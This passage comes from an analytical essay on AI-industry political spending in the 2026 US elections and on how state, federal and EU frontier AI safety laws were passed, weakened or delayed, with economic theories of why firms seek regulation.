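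Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39 percent of the vote. Bloomberg's post-election report, carried by NDTV Profit, suggests that Bores's defeat may have been Leading the Future's most prominent achievement. But observers had expected Lasher to win anyway, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, put $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. A sum that large would have had to go through an outside group, so Lasher had substantial outside support unrelated to AI companies. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat, and inferred that the network knew it was not responsible.

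The result also did little to keep supporters of regulation out of Congress. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. He said on election night that he would not take direction from either company.

Writing an AI safety law brought Bores $8 million of attacks and at least $13 million of support, and he lost to a rival with similar views and a lower profile on the issue. This might give another politician a reason to let someone else lead on regulation, but it gives her little reason to oppose it. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in the House that November with help from Public First.

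Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The attacks may also have helped him, because they made a state legislator nationally known and gave Public First a reason to defend him. But he still lost, and nobody can separate the effect of the attacks from that of the larger sum spent in his favor, so it is more plausible that the attacks helped his cause than that they won him votes.

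### Two donors withdraw

The Bores campaign cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman had planned to give it a second $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites the New York Times as reporting that he made the decision in September. In mid-October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

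Brockman faced a penalty for contributing, which is a selective incentive in reverse. A developer's employees could impose it, unlike ordinary voters, because the company depends on its employees and cannot easily replace them.

The withdrawals also help explain why the network spent much less than its early announcements implied. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Bloomberg describes the same sum as committed, and commitments can fall through, as Brockman's second gift did. After the election, Bloomberg put the network's spending at $54 million or more.

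### The results in November

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won (85 percent), as did 10 of Public First's 17 (59 percent). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that point. CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* later reported that Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, whom Leading the Future had backed, lost one of them. Bloomberg did not name the other, so Leading the Future's final total is either 41 or 42 wins.

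These percentages are a poor measure of influence, because a super PAC can get a high win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. If 40 of the 48 candidates had a 97 percent chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance, about 43 would win without help. White calls this the "back the winners" strategy and finds it in the crypto industry too. In 2024, 27 of the 39 candidates that one crypto advocacy group endorsed had at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

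Donating to a candidate who is sure to win may still buy access, but it does not guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, and he later supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

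Competitive races are a better test because the money could plausibly have changed the outcome. The table lists eight of these races, using figures from Sataua, White, the Daily Caller News Foundation and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Some of the spending came during the primaries.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
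| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Mississippi, Senate | Leading the Future: part of a $2 million campaign in several states, for Hyde-Smith (R) | Scott Colom (D) |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against him | Sam Forstag (D) |
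| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
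| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Democrats won all of these races in which they had a candidate (Ricketts faced an independent). Leading the Future won only when it supported a Democrat, and the same was true of Public First except in Nebraska. Voters were unhappy about prices and a war in Iran, and Democrats flipped at least eight Senate seats. The candidates' party therefore explains these results much better than the AI money does.

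White also counted the competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money. Their side lost nine of the first twelve that news organizations called, and the groups had spent $74.7 million on those nine races. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate two years after his defeat. His win is a serious problem for Fairshake's strategy, because other politicians can now see that a candidate won despite its most expensive attack ever. The $74.7 million total is much less informative about the effect of AI money, since most of it came from crypto groups.

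### South Carolina and the retreat from competitive races

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's race than on any other competitive race in November. Sources disagree about the amount because they count different committees. American Mission alone spent more than $2 million supporting Graham. Bloomberg attributes $4.1 million to Leading the Future's network, and Sataua's total of $4.8 million also includes Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used this support against Graham by calling her "Data Center Darline".

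*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Carson, who runs the rival network, as concluding that "being pro-data center can't help you." A comparison with Mississippi suggests that AI mattered less to the South Carolina result than this implies. Donald Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 and Andrews won it by about 4, a swing of about 22 points toward the Democrat. The swing was similar in Mississippi, where AI was a much less prominent issue. Trump won that state by 20 points, and Colom narrowly won it after campaigning mainly on health care and the cost of living. Building the Future also began supporting Graham only when she was already in trouble, and there is little evidence that its money caused her defeat.

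Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on the primaries, according to TechCrunch. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

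Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. Leading the Future instead says that money does more in a primary, where it can make a candidate better known and influence the candidate's approach to AI. This makes sense, because primary voters choose among candidates of the same party and so cannot decide by party loyalty. Public First also withdrew from most general-election races even though its position was popular, so fear of voters cannot be the whole explanation.

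The network had money left over, just over $20 million according to WIRED and $30 million according to a Russian report on Public First's plans, *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). Both networks intend to spend again in 2028, and unspent money can still deter politicians. It will deter fewer of them if they expect the donors to back out or think voters will punish them for siding with the industry. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear those voters more than the super PACs.

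### A contest within the industry

Election spending on AI was fairly even, although one would expect it to be lopsided if developers organize and the public does not. Bloomberg reports at least $54 million from Leading the Future and more than $63 million from Public First, although the second figure comes from Public First itself. White's tracker gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, but it covers only House and Senate races. Public First's figure may also include other costs, such as work by its nonprofit.

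An earlier snapshot of the tracker showed Leading the Future slightly ahead, with $24.7 million to Public First's $20.8 million. Rogelberg cites a June count that includes smaller groups and puts the pro-regulation side ahead, with nearly $28 million to $22 million. The totals were close enough that neither side could have won simply by outspending the other.

Leading the Future fits Olson's account of small groups well. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave $75 million, and every other company that wanted light regulation could benefit without paying. Public First fits the theory less well. Its named donors are mostly an AI company, its chief executive and employees of its competitors. The undisclosed $30 million may have come from elsewhere, but the group was not funded by millions of small donations from people whom safety rules would protect.

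Without Public First, the contest would have looked much more like the one the theory predicts. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation. Guardrails Alliance spent about $3 million on the Montana and North Carolina races and on helping to defeat Jimmy Gomez, the incumbent in a California race. Together, the two groups spent less than a fifth of what Leading the Future did. The balance between the two sides therefore depended on Anthropic and others in the industry continuing to want stricter rules, whatever their motives.

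Leading the Future can lose elections and still get much of what it wants. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans kept at least 44 seats, enough to block a safety bill if they vote together. But even with every Republican in favor, the single national standard that Leading the Future wants would need about 15 Democratic votes.

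## What happened to AI safety bills

The Senate's 60-vote rule, which Leading the Future's spokesman counted on to stop safety bills, makes existing law harder to change. Since 2024, obstacles like it have stopped some AI safety bills, but they have also kept the industry from overriding the safety laws that states passed.

### Why stopping a bill is easier than passing one

Suppose a bill in Congress has to get through seven stages: a committee and a floor vote in the House, a committee in the Senate, the vote to end debate, the final Senate vote, agreement between the chambers on one text, and the president's signature. If it has an 80 percent chance at each stage, independent of the others, its chance of becoming law is 21 percent. Opponents who halve its chance at one stage, perhaps by persuading a committee chair not to schedule it, halve its chance overall. Supporters who guarantee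 its passage at that stage raise the overall chance only to 26 percent. To double the original 21 percent, they would have to raise its chance at all seven stages to about 88 percent.

Opponents can also pick the stage where they have the fewest people to persuade. That may be one person, such as a committee chair or a governor. In Congress, 41 senators can sustain a filibuster, and 34 can uphold a president's veto.

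A frontier safety bill in Utah failed after the White House sent a letter opposing it. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. As Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts, the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. The White House's role is documented, but there is no similar evidence that a company asked it to intervene. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

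### California's veto and SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, had introduced the bill that year to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have needed the ability to shut down models under their control, and the state attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

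Companies had changed the bill before it reached the governor. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive in 2024, the bill's sponsor said that he had worked all year with Anthropic and open-source advocates to improve it. Anthropic had asked legislators to drop a planned regulatory division and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and that August they did both. The bill also became stricter in at least one respect. A California State Assembly committee had earlier proposed that audits begin in 2028, but the final text had them begin in 2026.

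Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry to defeat it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not overridden one in more than four decades.

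Newsom objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53, which also covers only large models and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Model size therefore cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

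The duties had changed much more. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. A 2025 DeepLearning.AI article, *The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills*, notes that SB 1047 would have subjected developers to outside audits and made them liable for how people used their models. SB 53 contains neither provision and does not forbid releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, so a developer that published a weak framework and followed it could comply.

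The provisions that disappeared were among those developers had most disliked, so the veto left them with a lighter law. It is less clear whether their lobbying caused the veto. Newsom may have feared, even without lobbying, that strict duties would drive companies out of the state. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly says he acknowledged the risks in his veto message, and he then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, which is mostly what SB 53 requires.

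SB 53 has applied since January 2026, the month when SB 1047's audits would have begun. California now regulates the companies, but less strictly than the legislature first voted to.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor weakened a safety bill without vetoing it. A governor there can offer to sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in their next session. This lets the governor use the threat of a veto to renegotiate a bill that both chambers have already passed.

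The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against the bill, and she proposed replacing most of it with the text of California's law. The sponsors, including Alex Bores, negotiated some of their provisions back into the bill.

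Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on terms that removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee the developers. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 0.05 percent of revenue to 0.005 percent. Neither fine would deter such a company much, so the loss of the deployment ban probably matters more than the lower fines.

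The RAISE Act is a clear case of dilution, because its final text requires much less of developers than the earlier version. The companies wanted that result, but Hochul also said that following California would create a common standard for the two states, which might persuade a governor even if no company had lobbied her. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois then restored the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Its legislature passed SB 315, which adds the audits to duties like those in SB 53, shortly before early June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Connecticut also passed a broad AI law that spring. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA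 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Veto points favor a bill's opponents within any one legislature, but the United States has 50 state legislatures. A developer that sells the same model everywhere has to satisfy the strictest large state, so supporters of a rule can lose in several states and still get much of what they want by winning in one. Opponents have to keep winning in state after state, which gives them a strong reason to move the decision to Congress.

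### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Because it went through budget reconciliation, the filibuster did not apply, and Republicans, who held 53 Senate seats, could pass it without Democratic votes. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

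Industry groups and some Republicans had supported the proposal to block state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* (2026). Governors, consumer advocates, child-safety groups and lawmakers from both parties opposed it, warning that it would wipe out state protections before Congress had enacted any of its own.

The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was among senators. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once he could see that he had lost. But he lost even though he had offered to shorten the ban to five years, his party controlled both chambers and the presidency, and the procedure required only a simple majority. A defeat under such favorable conditions is evidence that developers cannot buy whatever law they want. It is weaker evidence that the unorganized public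 has power, because the moratorium would have taken authority away from governors and state attorneys general, who are organized.

Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws by implication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

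The order changed no state law by itself, and it did not stop states from regulating frontier developers. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, and Illinois passed its audit law the following spring.

Colorado offers better evidence that the order had an effect. The state replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on xAI's and the Justice Department's lawsuits against it. The new version relies on notices to consumers, and EPIC says it drops "many important safety and testing requirements." But the 2024 act mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado's legislators had also postponed it before the order existed, so the lawsuits may have sped up a retreat that had already begun.

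### The case for one national rule

Many supporters of a single national rule want something different from the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state AI regulation without replacing it. They argue that companies operating nationwide should not have to follow many different sets of rules, and that Congress should decide the issue. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

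Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave examples of the problem in a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. States may define an AI product differently, so a company cannot tell which of its services a law covers. Some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. Schruers thinks inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and some may withdraw from the more difficult states. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness.

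Catastrophic risk also crosses state lines, since an accident in California could kill people in Ohio. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot train it under 50 sets of rules. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, said in the same debate that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states.

Some of these arguments fit frontier laws less well than they fit other AI laws. New York borrowed much of its text from California, so the frontier laws differ less than one would expect from a count of 131 new statutes. Their heaviest duties also fall on very large companies, not on the small businesses that Schruers worries about. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is also weak support for preemption, because about $561 billion of that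 is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumes rather than measures.

The argument for uniformity is weak mainly because it does not settle how strict the uniform rule should be. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepted in the debate that federal legislation could provide consistency, but he wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A national rule that strict would remove the patchwork of state laws as completely as a lax one. Schruers himself said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective."

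The White House wanted a light national rule. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that its March 2026 framework called on Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. The industry's opponents had enough votes to demand something in return for preemption, and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, tried to make it more acceptable by adding protections that other groups wanted. A summary from her office pairs federal duties to manage catastrophic risk with preemption of state laws on the same subject. By June she was negotiating a package that could include children's online safety bills.

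### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years.

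DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft bill could override three state laws on frontier developers. A safety group told Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little against the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the preemption in court to get state measures struck down. Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

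Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could no longer impose new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, and their protections for minors. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

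The bill would replace those laws with duties that are stricter in several ways. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply by publishing a weak one. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an independent organization to assess its safeguards continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. Fines for defying a suspension order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

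Members of both parties presented the FRONTIER Act as a bargain that would give developers one clear standard and the public more protection. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws.

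The reasons the preemption clause became narrower are unusually well documented. A statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *What They're Saying* (2026), attributes the change to seven weeks of feedback from interested groups. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Politicians like to appear responsive, so their own account deserves some suspicion. But the text did change in the direction critics had asked for, and Public Knowledge, which did not have billions at stake, changed its position when that happened. This would be hard to explain if only money and industry pressure changed bills.

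The critics got only some of the changes they wanted. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that the narrower preemption had no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have lapsed after three years. Preemption would also begin immediately, while the market for independent verifiers would take years to develop, so for a time developers might face neither state nor federal audits. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also helps lead Public First.

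Carson also objected to how the bill handles the decision to release a model. The bill defines an acceptable safeguard as one that leaves the model's anticipated benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, and the developer makes the initial decision. Since most of the harm would fall on others, the developer has reason to judge the comparison in favor of release. The independent verifiers and the emergency orders are supposed to correct this, but a verifier paid by the company it assesses has its own incentive to be lenient. The bill requires Congress's auditors to report each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

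The preemption clause changed again after Democrats won both chambers in November. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption. If federal law required one audit a year, a state could still require two, which a ceiling would prohibit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

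The timing suggests that the election led to the weaker preemption. In July, Trahan needed Republican votes to pass anything in the House, but from January she would not. The groups that had asked for weaker preemption all summer got much more of what they wanted once their allies were about to control the agenda.

A federal floor would give the industry little of what it wanted from a national rule, because developers would still have to meet the strictest state's requirements. It could also produce lawsuits over which laws count as more protective. If a state required more frequent audits than Congress but imposed smaller fines, a court would have to decide whether the state's law was stronger overall.

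### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act already contains binding rules, and companies there pressed to delay them. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices.

They got a delay only for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the duties to December 2, 2027, for most of these systems and to August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 months and a year. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

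Europe postponed parts of its AI law, but the duties for developers of general-purpose models kept their timetable. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These additional rules, which deal with catastrophic risk, were not postponed.

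Business pressure probably contributed to the delay of the rules for high-risk systems. But the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, and several governments had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules, so even a legislator who wanted the rules to work could have voted for more time. Companies had asked just as openly for relief on general-purpose models and did not get it, so their request alone cannot explain the delay.

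### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and no company pays a fine for breaking it.

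The accord resembles parts of the FRONTIER Act without the enforcement. A developer that skipped a required audit for a year could owe up to $365 million under the bill but would owe nothing under the accord. A voluntary agreement can still be useful if it starts sooner than a law would, and a company might hesitate to break a public promise. But such an agreement can also weaken demand for a law, because politicians can cite it as a reason not to pass one.

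There is little sign that the accord has had that effect. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced and had not moved by September, so the accord cannot explain why the bill stalled. Trahan proposed a stricter version less than two months after the signing.

It is also doubtful that companies persuaded the president to choose promises over rules. Reuters reported on September 9 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules, though it may still have preferred mild ones. Trump said publicly that month that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. The companies may have welcomed an agreement without penalties, but Trump's own view was reason enough for him to offer one.

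### The position in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will then hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump.

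Preemption without safety duties has even worse prospects, because it cannot pass a Democratic House. Delay makes preemption harder still, because the longer Congress waits, the more state laws it will have to displace, as Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, observed in May. Unless the parties agree on an exchange like the one Obernolte and Trahan tried in July, the main binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk will remain state laws.

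| Measure | What changed | Likely cause | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor's veto; SB 53 then omitted its audits, liability and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Industry lobbying and the governor's own doubts, in unknown proportion | Dead; SB 53 in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor removed the deployment ban and cut the maximum first fine from $10 million to $1 million | Industry lobbying, and a wish to match California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
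| Illinois SB 315 | Added independent audits | State legislators went ahead despite federal threats | Law, though the July FRONTIER Act would override it |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in the state Senate | White House letter | Sponsor plans to reintroduce it |
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws | Senate removed it from the budget bill, 99 to 1 | Opposition from both parties, state officials and advocacy groups | Dead |
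| Executive Order 14365 | Threatened states with lawsuits and loss of funds | The president's policy, which the industry welcomed | In force, but has overturned no frontier law |
| FRONTIER Act | Narrower preemption in July; a floor in the November outline | Criticism from advocacy groups and state lawmakers, then the election | In committee; lapses in January |
| EU Omnibus | Delayed high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months, but not those for general-purpose models | Business pressure and late technical standards | In force |
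| White House accord | Promised outside audits without legal penalties | The president's opposition to binding rules | Voluntary |

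## When firms and other organized interests disagree

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, although the law regulates Anthropic, and later funded a group that campaigns for stricter rules. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz and the president of OpenAI paid for an opposing campaign. The simple collective-action argument treats the AI industry as one actor that loses from any safety rule, so it cannot explain why a developer would ask for one. In the model of lobbying over a safety rule, such a split lowers φ, the share of the industry's cost that the lobbying reflects, which makes the rule stricter. Whether the stricter rule also serves the public depends partly on what the companies asking for it hope to gain.

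### Why a company might ask for rules

A rule may hurt a company's rivals more than it hurts the company. Suppose every developer must spend $50 million a year to comply. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 12.5 percent for one that earns $400 million. The small developer raises its prices, and customers who spend $100 million a year move to the large one. If the large developer keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $60 million, which is $10 million more than it spends on compliance. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, point out that large companies can bear compliance costs more easily because much of the cost is fixed. They also warn that the additional regulation the heads of Google and OpenAI called for that year could cement those companies'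 lead, whatever the two men intended.

A developer that sells the same model everywhere may also want one national rule because it is cheaper to follow than many state rules. In August 2025, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to harmonize California's rules with national and international standards (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had already said it would sign the European Union's code of practice, so harmonized rules would have added little to its costs.

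A third reason is that an accident at one company can hurt all the others. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because a second accident anywhere might have closed every reactor. AI developers could want rules that restrain their most careless competitor for the same reason. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a technical lead "will matter little" if people do not trust AI enough to use it.

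Finally, a company's leaders may fear the risk. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety, as Rogelberg recounts. Neither company had much revenue to protect then, so at least some of the founders' concern must have predated any commercial reason to express it.

The four motives lead to different predictions about what a company will support.

| Motive | What the company should favor | What would count against the motive |
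|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Large fixed costs and few exemptions | It asks lawmakers to exempt smaller rivals |
| One rule instead of many | Preemption, even with weak federal duties | It supports new state laws, or a federal floor that states may exceed |
| Fear of an accident elsewhere | Rules for every company that could cause a visible accident | It cares as much about dangers that customers would never hear of |
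| Fear of catastrophe | Costly duties on itself, including limits on release | It opposes whichever provisions would restrain it most |

A public endorsement is weak evidence of a company's motives because it fits all four. The amendments a company requests are more informative, particularly those requested in private, where Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought companies were less supportive of regulation. Even then, a company's executives may have several motives and may not know which matters most.

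### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew it, and he met industry representatives who feared he would get a costly rule removed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they make money when their legal competitors are closed. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the two groups don't need to cooperate or like each other.

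Yandle thought that officials had their own reasons to accept simple, uniform rules, which are easy to enforce and leave fewer chances to make a mistake. He describes petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. The bootleggers can therefore influence the form of a rule even when it exists because of public concern. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle calls the theory crude, though other economists had by then used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

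The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists and considers many of them sincere. The bootleggers are the established developers, who face strong competition, which gives them a reason to want rules that slow their competitors down. By its account, quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead with another ten close behind. The established companies have also done the initial work of organizing politically, while future founders are still a latent group in Olson's sense.

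This shows that developers have a motive, but not that they act on it. The comparison is also flawed, because Yandle's bootleggers profited by ignoring the closing law, whereas a developer that asks for audits will have to undergo them. Anthropic is more like a saloon owner who supports Sunday closing. Auditors, who would sell the required audits, and developers too small for the law to cover are closer to bootleggers. A bootlegger's profit also doesn't make a law bad, since Sunday closing can reduce drunkenness no matter who else benefits.

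R Street prefers private rule-makers, such as insurers and rating agencies, which would lose customers if their assurances proved false. That could work for harms to a company's own users, who can switch to a competitor. It is much less convincing for catastrophic risk, because most of the people at risk do not choose the rating agency. Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent, since they gave their highest grades to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2008.

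### David Sacks and Anthropic

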